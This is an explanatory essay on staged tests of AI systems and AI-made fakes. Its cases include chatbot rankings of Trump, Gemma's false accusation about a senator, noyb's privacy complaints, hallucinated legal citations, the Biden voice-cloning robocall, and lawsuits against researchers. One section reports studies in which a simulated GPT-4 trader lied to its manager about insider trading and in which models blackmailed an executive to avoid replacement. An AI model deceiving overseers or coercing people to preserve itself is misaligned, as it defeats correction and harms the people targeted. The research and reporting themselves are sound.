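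The group published its prompt, the date and the names of the products, so anyone can repeat the test, which most viral screenshots don't allow. It also reported the answers it liked. But it asked only one question and, as described, got one answer from each chatbot, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT would give the same ranking if asked again. *SAFE-Teen* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose concerns appeal more to the other side of American politics, tested far more conversations or prompts. *How NOT to test AI models*, a blog post about the case, called the group's paper "woefully inadequate" as a test.

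The scoring is a bigger problem than the sample size. A wrong registration deadline is a factual error, but a ranking of presidents depends on what the ranker counts. Grok and DeepSeek gave weight to Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. Gemini and ChatGPT gave weight to his reaction to the 2017 far-right march in Charlottesville, where he spoke of "very fine people on both sides". The group calls the usual reading of that remark a hoax, because Trump also condemned neo-Nazis. Its complaint is fair if a chatbot left out the condemnation, but an error in one sentence doesn't make the ranking false.

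*Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, an announcement from the Missouri Attorney General's office, called the prompt "a straightforward historical question" and the answers deeply misleading. Bailey wrote to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft under the state's law against deceptive business practices and demanded internal records on how they select and censor inputs. The announcement lists Copilot among the chatbots that gave misleading answers, but names only the other three as ranking Trump last. Either his office got a different answer from Copilot, or it accused Microsoft over a ranking that Copilot had declined to give.

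Reporters at JTA, a Jewish news agency, asked ChatGPT the question themselves, and The Forward published their story as *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri’s top lawyer threatens*. Brown (2025) argued in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that no judge would find an objective answer to such a question. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that a state can't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how companies' products rank a president. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply.

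Two months earlier, 28 attorneys general had also relied on a staged test when they wrote to Meta about sexual role-play. Their case was much stronger because hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot shouldn't have sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. The problem with Bailey's letters was that they treated a contested opinion as a failure. A progressive official who threatened a company over a chatbot's praise for Trump would have the same problem.

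### A senator's question to Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google in autumn 2025 about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and adapt. At a Senate hearing, she had already questioned a Google representative about false child abuse allegations that Gemma had produced about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing the company. Gemma was then given a staged test of one question, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?"

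Google's Gemma model produced a claim that Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of sexual misconduct during a 1987 state senate campaign, with links to news articles. In a reply quoted in eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim*, Blackburn said that none of it was true, "not even the campaign year, which was actually 1998", and that the links led to error pages or unrelated stories.

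Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. According to Outlook Business, the company said that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, and it kept the model available through the API. Meta similarly argued in 2024 that people were using the wrong product when they tested Llama 2, and the argument is as strong here as it was then. Gemma was never Google's consumer chatbot, but Google had put it on a website where the public could ask it about a senator.

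In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), a release about her second letter, Blackburn objected that developers still had the model and that people had downloaded it more than 200 million times. (She wrote "200 million people", but download counts include repeat and automated downloads.) She reported that Google had called such hallucinations unavoidable in all language models. Gemini didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question, which she took as proof that Google could have prevented the error. She told the company to shut its models down until it could control them.

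The Gemini comparison shows that a false accusation wasn't an inevitable answer to her question, but not that Google could have made Gemma as reliable, since Gemini is larger and has safeguards and web search. Safeguards on Google's servers also don't apply when people run a model on their own computers. Google could have declined to release Gemma, or trained it not to answer questions about whether named people have committed crimes. The second option would have had few drawbacks.

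Blackburn's other claim, that the answer was part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, needs a different test. Two conservatives had found false accusations about themselves, but neither example shows what Gemma would have invented about a Democrat. A small model may well invent a story when asked a leading question about a crime by almost anyone it has little information about. An outsider could test for bias as the old résumé audit did, by asking the identical question about all 100 senators, 20 times each, and comparing the parties. The test would require 2,000 short answers, and because anyone can download Gemma, it could be run on a fixed version that Google can't quietly change. Without that comparison, Blackburn had good evidence of a serious defect but almost none of political bias.

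### One false biography

A single false answer has more legal force under European privacy law than in any of the American cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate. Organisations owe this duty to each person, so someone can complain about one false biography of themselves without showing that the error is common.

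The Austrian campaign group noyb has based two complaints against OpenAI on this rule. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that the first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure who asked ChatGPT for his own birthday and repeatedly got the wrong date. OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the data, saying that correction wasn't possible. The birthday was a clever choice because the error is trivial and the question is hard to call manipulative, which leaves only the legal issue of whether a company may offer answers about people that it can't correct.

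noyb's second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was invented, though it included some true details about his family. noyb (2025) filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

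OpenAI replied that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that couldn't yet search the web, so outsiders can't easily reproduce it in the current product. Searching should help with most names, but it doesn't remove a false association from the underlying model, which is why noyb also asked for changes to the model.

Neither complaint has led to a known decision. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the birthday case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in the EU, passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year. The Irish regulator also took over the Holmen case, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio within days of a senator's letter, while the Holmen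 complaint, which has a firmer legal basis, has gone 20 months without a ruling. However, only a ruling would bind other companies.

### Counting errors in real use

Unlike screenshots, court decisions provide a record of AI errors from people's real work. Lawyers and people representing themselves have used chatbots to write court filings, and some of those filings cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began listing the resulting decisions in April 2025. By November 2026 he had listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

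Charlotin explains on his website that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. No entry depends on a tester's choice of prompt, and a judge has usually looked at each error. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the list to study which lawyers file such documents, a question nobody could answer from a collection of viral screenshots.

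The database counts cases but doesn't show how common they are. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn said the problem "just is metastasizing in size". The database then had 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. When it had more than three times as many, Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many, all things considered. Both can be right, since the count had grown very quickly and American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. The true number of invented citations is certainly higher than the database shows, because courts don't catch or mention every one.

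The database's latest quarterly counts will probably grow. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models. Subtracting those cases from the total leaves 944 from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held when Bloomberg Government reported on it at the end of December 2025. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them. The fall from 462 to 376 may be real, but most of the drop to 117 comes from incomplete data.

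A British list shows no such improvement. Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. His 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that inclusion doesn't prove that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, but this doesn't show that lawyers are more careful, because the list doesn't include how many filings each group made.

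The official response to these errors has been narrower than the response to viral ones. Judges have warned or fined filers, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. These measures are reasonable because a filer can check a citation in minutes.

Courts can keep such records because an opposing lawyer and a judge both have reason to look up every case. Health answers have no equivalent. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. Lists of AI incidents compiled from the news don't fill the gap. The *Guardian*'s health test appears as an incident in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under the title *Google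 AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). The monitor's AI-generated summary describes users as directly at risk, although the newspaper had entered the queries itself as a test. Incident counts based on such lists therefore include some staged tests.

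## Demonstrations that stage the harm itself

Voice-cloning software that convincingly copies a president is working as designed, unlike a search engine that recommends eating rocks. To show how such a tool can be misused, someone has to make the fake, and some demonstrators also send it to people who don't know it is fake. This kind of demonstration proves that the misuse is possible but doesn't produce a failure rate. It is mostly useful for showing how cheap and easy the misuse is.

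### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The call used Biden's catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, though people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who specialised in getting voters to the polls, had arranged the calls. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructs how he did it, mostly from emails and an interview with him. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked a robocall company to place about 25,000 calls that Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, the New Orleans street magician Paul Carpenter, who cloned the voice with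 ElevenLabs software and returned two versions in just over an hour. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

Kramer also needed a number to show on voters' caller ID. He looked in campaign finance filings and found the treasurer of a committee that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name, then told the calling company to display the treasurer's mobile number. The company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. The first confused voter rang the treasurer at about 6:17, and ten more calls had come in by eight. The treasurer spent the time until the primary trying to correct the message.

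The next morning Kramer texted Carpenter a news story about the calls with the word "shhhhhhh". Kramer said nothing in public for weeks. On 23 February Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording and that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer came forward three days later. In an interview for *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024), he said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI and had planned to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary. He estimated that $500 had bought $5 million of media coverage.

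Nobody can check whether Kramer planned to confess. The timing is consistent with his account, since the South Carolina Republican primary took place the day after Carpenter spoke. But Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, and according to Carpenter, Kramer had said that nobody could trace the calls. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme, and Kramer said he had acted alone. If Carpenter had kept quiet, the public might never have learned that the calls were a demonstration.

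### Whether the calls produced the ruling

On 8 February 2024 the FCC announced that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice", covers voices made with AI. Kramer took credit for this kind of change, telling a radio host that without him the regulations "would have never changed", but the dates don't support his claim.

| Date | Event |
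|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | The FCC opens an inquiry and states that voice cloning appears to fall under the 1991 law |
| 16 January 2024 | Attorneys general from 26 states ask the FCC to confirm this |
| 21 January | Kramer's calls go out |
| 31 January | The FCC's chair proposes the ruling |
| 2 February | The commissioners adopt it |
| 8 February | The FCC publishes it |
| 23 February | Carpenter identifies Kramer |

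The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirms the position the agency had taken in November, and no commenter opposed it. The main text doesn't discuss the Biden calls, but a footnote cites a news story about them, next to one about scammers who imitate people's relatives. One commissioner discussed the calls prominently in his separate statement.

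The calls probably made the FCC move faster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the chair's proposal as an apparent response to both the calls and the attorneys general. That seems right, because an agency can easily delay an uncontroversial ruling for months. But the calls didn't change what the FCC decided. When the commissioners voted, nobody had publicly identified Kramer or heard his explanation, so they were reacting to what looked like an ordinary dirty trick.

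The ruling was also narrower than headlines about a ban suggested. According to JD Supra, callers may still use AI voices if they follow the existing rules, which generally means getting consent first. Kramer's message was a recording, so the law's limits on recorded calls would have applied even if a human impressionist had voiced it.

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to exempt political organisations from the consent rule when they call mobile phones with AI voices. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) used the Biden calls to illustrate the danger of such calls. The FCC invited comments on the request, but a spokesperson told Reuters the agency had "zero plans" to act on it, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), an explainer on a small AI site.

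### The fine, the trial and the lawsuit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm, and not under the February ruling (Inside Global Tech, 2024). The agency checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because it considered the conduct egregious. At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19 million. Kramer had told the public that there was too little regulation, but the FCC was able to fine him under a law that predated voice cloning. Lingo Telecom, which had carried many of the calls, settled for $1 million.

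Kramer never responded to the proposed fine and has refused to pay it. In June 2026, in a case about AT&T and Verizon, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue fines, but Coats explains in *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) that a company that refuses to pay can insist on a jury trial before the government collects. The same reasoning would presumably let Kramer argue his motive before a second jury.

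New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate over AI robocalls mimicking Biden (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). He went on trial in June 2025 on 11 counts of each and could have spent decades in prison. He testified that the calls were "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law didn't cover the primary, which they called a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee hadn't sanctioned it. They also argued that Biden wasn't a declared candidate there and that the message never gave his name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Jurors don't give reasons, so we don't know whether they believed he meant well or just thought the statutes didn't apply.

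The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that helps people vote, and three voters who received the calls had meanwhile sued Kramer. He never appeared, and on 21 November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment, ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from making similar calls nationwide. The League called the judgment a critical precedent, but it is a weak one because nobody argued the other side. Kramer told a reporter that he wouldn't pay because a jury had already acquitted him, and he called the lawsuit a publicity stunt (Insurance Journal, 2025). The acquittal doesn't help him much, because the civil case rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof.

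### Lawmakers who made their own fakes

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI with a recording that sounded like him. He then told the room that software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and that ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The following month, he and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. The demonstration didn't address liability, which was the issue the senators disagreed about.

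In September 2024, David Pocock, an independent Australian senator, posted deepfakes (AI-made footage of real people saying things they never said) in which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, each backed a total ban on gambling advertising. Pocock wanted parliament to outlaw AI in election material before the next federal vote. According to The Nightly, he introduced the clips as if they were real and then revealed that they were fake. Someone who saw a trimmed copy could miss that disclosure. The clips also promoted the gambling advertising ban, which Pocock himself supported.

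Pocock was right about the law. His fellow senator David Shoebridge told SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads* that a fake video of the prime minister would be legal if it carried the authorisation that election advertising requires. But the government didn't adopt the ban before Australia voted in May 2025. Later that year, Pocock introduced a different bill, about people's rights over deepfakes made without their consent, with exceptions for journalism and satire. Such exceptions matter to people who stage demonstrations, since a simple ban on AI in election material could have covered Pocock's own videos.

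A fake can also be too unconvincing to demonstrate the danger. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, mentions that a cautionary deepfake of Shoebridge, commissioned by Australia's public broadcaster, gave him an American accent.

In May 2025 Laura McClure, a New Zealand MP, held up in parliament a nude deepfake of herself that she said had taken her less than five minutes to make. By using her own likeness, she avoided involving anybody else. She was promoting a member's bill to extend the law on intimate images to deepfakes. The picture drew attention around the world, but a member's bill normally reaches a debate only if parliament draws it in a ballot, and publicity couldn't affect the draw.

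### Reporters' tests of Grok

By the start of 2026, people could reply to a post to get the images McClure had warned about. Users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. After a scandal, X restricted the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

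Reuters checked whether the fix worked. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other, with prompts stating that the person pictured hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in ten, so the test isn't good evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request. xAI, the company behind Grok, replied with its stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't address the results.

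The test checked whether a promised safeguard worked, as did the later tests of OpenAI's alerts to parents, so it hardly matters that reporters wrote the prompts. There was also evidence that ordinary users made such requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of Grok's public images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Images of real victims had prompted regulators to act before Reuters published. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and the British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month. The reporters added evidence that X's announcement hadn't ended the problem, which is useful to an investigator deciding whether to accept a company's assurances.

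### Scenarios in which an AI agent misbehaves

Some researchers stage scenarios in which the AI system itself causes the harm. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Apollo Research presented a simulated stock trader, run by GPT-4, that acted on an insider tip and then lied about it to its manager. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models at a fictional company could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and models from several developers often did so. Politicians who want mandatory testing have cited such results, and in June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised the blackmail finding before a House committee. Critics object that the scenario dictates the result, since the researchers planted the secret and closed off the gentler options. The researchers reply that they are looking for possible failures before they occur, much as engineers crash cars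 on purpose. The critics are right that the test doesn't show how often models would resort to blackmail in real use, but it is still informative. Models behaved very differently in the same kind of scenario, and some rarely resorted to blackmail, so the result depended on the model as well as the set-up. A lawmaker who cites the finding should mention that the company was fictional.

### Deceiving people in order to warn them

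Kramer compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws. But airport testers have the airport's permission and don't make passengers miss flights. Kramer had no permission from Biden, the voters or the treasurer, and any voter who believed the message lost a chance to vote, which he couldn't restore by confessing later.

He also didn't need to deceive voters to make most of his point. Playing the recording to a journalist would have shown that a magician could clone a president's voice for $150. Live calls also test whether phone companies would carry the recording, but he could have tested that by calling volunteers. Deceiving voters added fear and news coverage. Kramer didn't survey them, so his scheme doesn't show how many people believed the voice. He argued that the calls hadn't suppressed turnout, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but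 Biden's margin doesn't show how many people stayed at home.

The best argument for real deception is that officials ignore hypothetical risks, and an exercise with a hundred volunteers would never have made the national news. This is probably true, but the argument is weaker because the FCC had already raised the question and said what it thought the answer was.

Mediaite's *Fake AI Biden Call Was Dirty Trick By Dem Rival’s Operative* reports that Kramer also described the calls as civil disobedience. Civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly and accepting the penalty. Kramer hid his identity by using someone else's phone number, and he hasn't paid the penalty.

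The other demonstrators show that a warning can achieve a lot without a victim. Blumenthal and McClure faked only themselves, and the Reuters reporters used their own and each other's photographs. Pocock's case is harder to judge because he faked Albanese and Dutton without their consent, though he revealed the fakes in the same video. Faking a politician for a few seconds to make a point about fakes seems defensible if the disclosure stays on screen throughout, so nobody can crop it out.

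## Legal and political risks for the testers

Kramer got into legal trouble for deceiving voters. Most testers deceive only a company, by giving a false age or wording a request to get past a filter, but they can still lose their accounts, be sued or be investigated by the government. The best-documented cases involve tests of the social network X rather than chatbots, but they raise many of the same legal questions, and Elon Musk controls both X and the company behind Grok.

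### Breaking the terms of service

Many staged tests break rules that the tester accepted when opening the account. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users from bypassing its safety measures or extracting answers automatically. A company can enforce such rules without going to court by closing the account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data that volunteers donated through a browser extension. A few weeks earlier, AlgorithmWatch, which later tested Bing Chat, had ended a study of Instagram after Facebook threatened to take action.

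American testers also used to worry about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, punishes unauthorised access to a computer, and it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper proposed audits of algorithms, and other researchers sued the government over this. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that creating fake job-seeker profiles to test for discrimination wouldn't be a crime under the act. Two years later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still bring civil claims under the act, and it isn't clear whether "security research" includes posing as a 13-year-old to ask for diet advice.

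### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

On 31 July 2023 X sued the Center, the group behind "Fake Friend", over reports on hate speech on the network. X alleged that the researchers had broken its terms by scraping posts (collecting them with automated software) and had gained unauthorised access to its data through another organisation's login. According to SHOOTonline, X claimed that the reports cost it millions when advertisers left.

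X did not sue for defamation, which would probably have required it to prove that the reports were false and that the Center knew this or recklessly ignored it. A contract claim requires neither. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and other civil liberties groups therefore argued that courts should refuse to enforce an anti-scraping term when a company uses it to get around the defamation standard.

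Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages at the hearing on 30 September 2026, and another doubted that the Center could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal still appears to be pending.

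If X won, an AI company could use the same reasoning to seek damages for lost subscriptions from almost anyone who published a jailbreak. Since suing, X has also changed its terms to set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day beyond the permitted limit, so X would not have to prove a loss.

### Did Media Matters manufacture its result?

On 16 November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the news media, published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands beside posts praising Hitler or the Nazis. Four days later X sued the group and its reporter, Eric Hananoki, in federal court in Texas. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) accepts that the ads appeared beside the posts but alleges that Media Matters "manufactured" the pairings and presented them as typical.

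X says its logs show that the testers used an account more than 30 days old, because X filters ads for newer accounts. According to X, the account followed only 30 others, compared with an average of 219, and all of them belonged either to extremists or to large brands. X says the testers then scrolled and refreshed until they were seeing 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. It also says they kept the account private, cropped the screenshots and left the set-up out of the article. X says that no other user saw the IBM, Comcast or Oracle ads beside the extremist posts, and that at most one other saw Apple's.

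Not all of these choices make the test less representative. Most people on X have presumably had their accounts for more than a month, so an older account is more realistic. Refreshing the feed packs 13 to 15 hours of ads into one hour, but it shouldn't change the chance that any one ad lands beside a Nazi post. The choice of 30 accounts does change that chance and makes the feed unlike almost anyone's.

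X's figure for how rare the pairings were is also easy to misread. X said in its complaint that they made up 0.0000009090909% of the day's impressions, or about one in 110 million. That counts only the pairings in the article, not every ad beside a pro-Nazi post. X also said that 99% of its measured ad placements in 2023 were beside content above an industry safety floor, which leaves about 1% that were not. The floor excludes more than Nazi content, so neither figure shows how often ads ran beside pro-Nazi posts. X could have calculated that from its logs, but didn't include it in the complaint's account of the facts.

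X argues that an honest reporter would have followed real users and recorded what they saw. If pairings really were as rare as one in 110 million, a tester would need to watch about 330 million ads to have a 95% chance of finding one. At one ad every ten seconds, that would take more than a century. This is the testers' best argument, because testing whether a safeguard can fail requires looking where failure is likely. Above the Law, a legal news site, adds that X had promised advertisers such placements were impossible, and that the placements were real even though the account was contrived.

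But a selective test can harm a company when readers mistake it for an ordinary one. Advertisers couldn't tell from the screenshots that the feed contained only extremists and brands, and "X has been placing ads" sounds like a regular practice. Legislators have the same difficulty. The ACLU's 2019 release about California lawmakers, for example, named neither the software nor the threshold. Texas courts accept that true statements can be defamatory when their arrangement or omissions leave a false impression, so X's argument isn't frivolous, although it sued for business disparagement, a related claim. Media Matters should have included two sentences describing the account, which would have answered most of the complaint.

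It is also hard to tell how much of X's loss the article caused. Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory on X the day before the article came out. X said in its complaint that Lionsgate, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony left even though their ads weren't in the article. Musk's post explains those departures more easily than the article does.

### Why one case ended and the other continues

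Breyer dismissed the case against the Center within eight months, while the case against Media Matters has lasted three years. Where a case is heard makes a big difference. A California law lets judges quickly throw out a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic through legal costs, and Breyer applied it. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court there has ruled that it doesn't apply in federal court. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls X's case against Media Matters "a classic example of a SLAPP".

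Neither side had its headquarters in Texas when X sued. Judge Reed O'Connor kept the case there because Media Matters had targeted companies based in the district, such as AT&T, Fortune (2024) reported. In August 2024 he let X's three claims of interference with contracts, interference with prospective business and disparagement proceed. The ruling took X's allegations as true, according to the opinion quoted in Reason's *X’s Lawsuit Against Media Matters Can Go Forward*, so it doesn't establish that Media Matters faked anything. In September 2025 he again refused to move the case to California, according to Koenig's *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit* (2025).

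X and Media Matters are still fighting over evidence. In April, the court ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). In July, it ordered X to produce public posts that the company had deleted, but not those that users had removed (Mealey's, *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute*, 2026).

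X's subsidiaries also sued in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked those cases, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025. MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025) reports that Media Matters had litigated in Ireland for over a year before objecting to the location. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that the group says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute. Media Matters laid off about a dozen staff in 2024.

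Even a weak lawsuit can take years to defend. Renée DiResta and other researchers who had tracked election rumours spent three years defending one that accused them of mass censorship. In *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit on 24 November. Her account is partisan because she is a defendant, but the result is not in doubt.

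### Pressure from governments

Officials have also taken action against several of the same groups:

| Official body | Target | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | Media Matters | Demanded documents, December 2023 | Judge blocked the demand, April 2024 |
| Missouri attorney general | Media Matters | Demanded donation and reporting records, March 2024 | Judge blocked the investigation |
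| FTC | Media Matters | Demanded documents, May 2025 | Judge blocked the demand, August 2025; FTC withdrew it, April 2026 |
| FTC | NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index | Demanded documents | FTC withdrew the demands, April 2026 |
| State Department | Imran Ahmed and four other Europeans | Imposed visa bans, December 2025 | Judge temporarily barred Ahmed's detention |

Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general at the time, investigated Media Matters over its test, though the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that his stated concern was fraudulent fundraising. He later demanded records from AI companies over a conservative group's test of their chatbots.

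The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers had colluded in politically motivated boycotts. That is a legitimate subject, since an agreement among competitors to boycott a company can break antitrust law. Publishing a report that persuades advertisers to leave is a different matter. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the FTC's demand covered finances, newsgathering and editorial decisions. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found evidence of "retaliatory animus", as Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports, and called the case a straightforward First Amendment violation. (The ACLU of D.C. supported Media Matters in court.)

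The FTC appealed, then dropped its demand a week after the hearing in April 2026. It also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard, which tests how often chatbots repeat false claims, and to the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The appeals court never ruled on the merits, so it set no precedent for the groups.

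The FTC may also have achieved much of what it wanted. MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters* reports that the agency said settlements with the ad agencies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP had resolved the matter. The ad agencies agreed not to use political or ideological tests when placing ads, according to The Washington Times (2026). If they now avoid such groups' findings to be safe, the testers will have lost part of their audience without a court ruling against them.

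On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, and four other Europeans from the US. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed. A State Department official justified Ahmed's inclusion by citing the Center's 2021 report on twelve prominent anti-vaccine campaigners, not its chatbot tests. One of the twelve was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary.

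Ahmed is British but lives in the US as a permanent resident with his American wife and child, so he could have faced deportation. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The order didn't decide whether the ban was lawful. The government has a serious argument that it can refuse entry to foreigners who campaign for restrictions on Americans' speech. But using immigration law against a resident for publishing research would give any foreign-born tester a reason to avoid controversial subjects.

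### How the risk changes the tests

These risks encourage testers to use the API. Consumer apps usually forbid automated use, while the API is designed for it, so the API is the safer way to send thousands of prompts. The company can then object that the tester used the wrong product, as Meta and Anthropic did after the election tests, even though its own terms are part of the reason the tester chose the API.

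Fear also makes testers more secretive. A tester who reveals an account's name before publication may lose the account or get special treatment from the company. But X cites the private Media Matters account as evidence of deceit. The order to hand over editorial information may also lead testers to keep fewer records, which would make their results harder to check. The best compromise is probably to keep the account secret during the test, then publish its settings, the number of tries, and both the successful and failed responses.

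### Protections that exist and protections that don't

In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed two safe harbours for good-faith AI research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they followed agreed rules, such as reporting serious flaws before publication. To stop abusers from claiming the same protection, universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension. Hundreds of people signed a supporting letter.

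Legal protection for testers is still patchy. Many companies promise not to sue people who report conventional security holes, but these promises often don't cover people who report harmful answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, but on the companies' terms, and OpenAI's programme for biological risks required a nondisclosure agreement. Such programmes may help to fix flaws, but they are no use to journalists. In 2024, US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for AI research, reasoning that the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from the copyright rule.

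The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a working safe harbour for testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate legally or technically for good-faith testing and publication. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The safety chapter concerns severe risks such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, so it might not protect a test of diet advice for teenagers.

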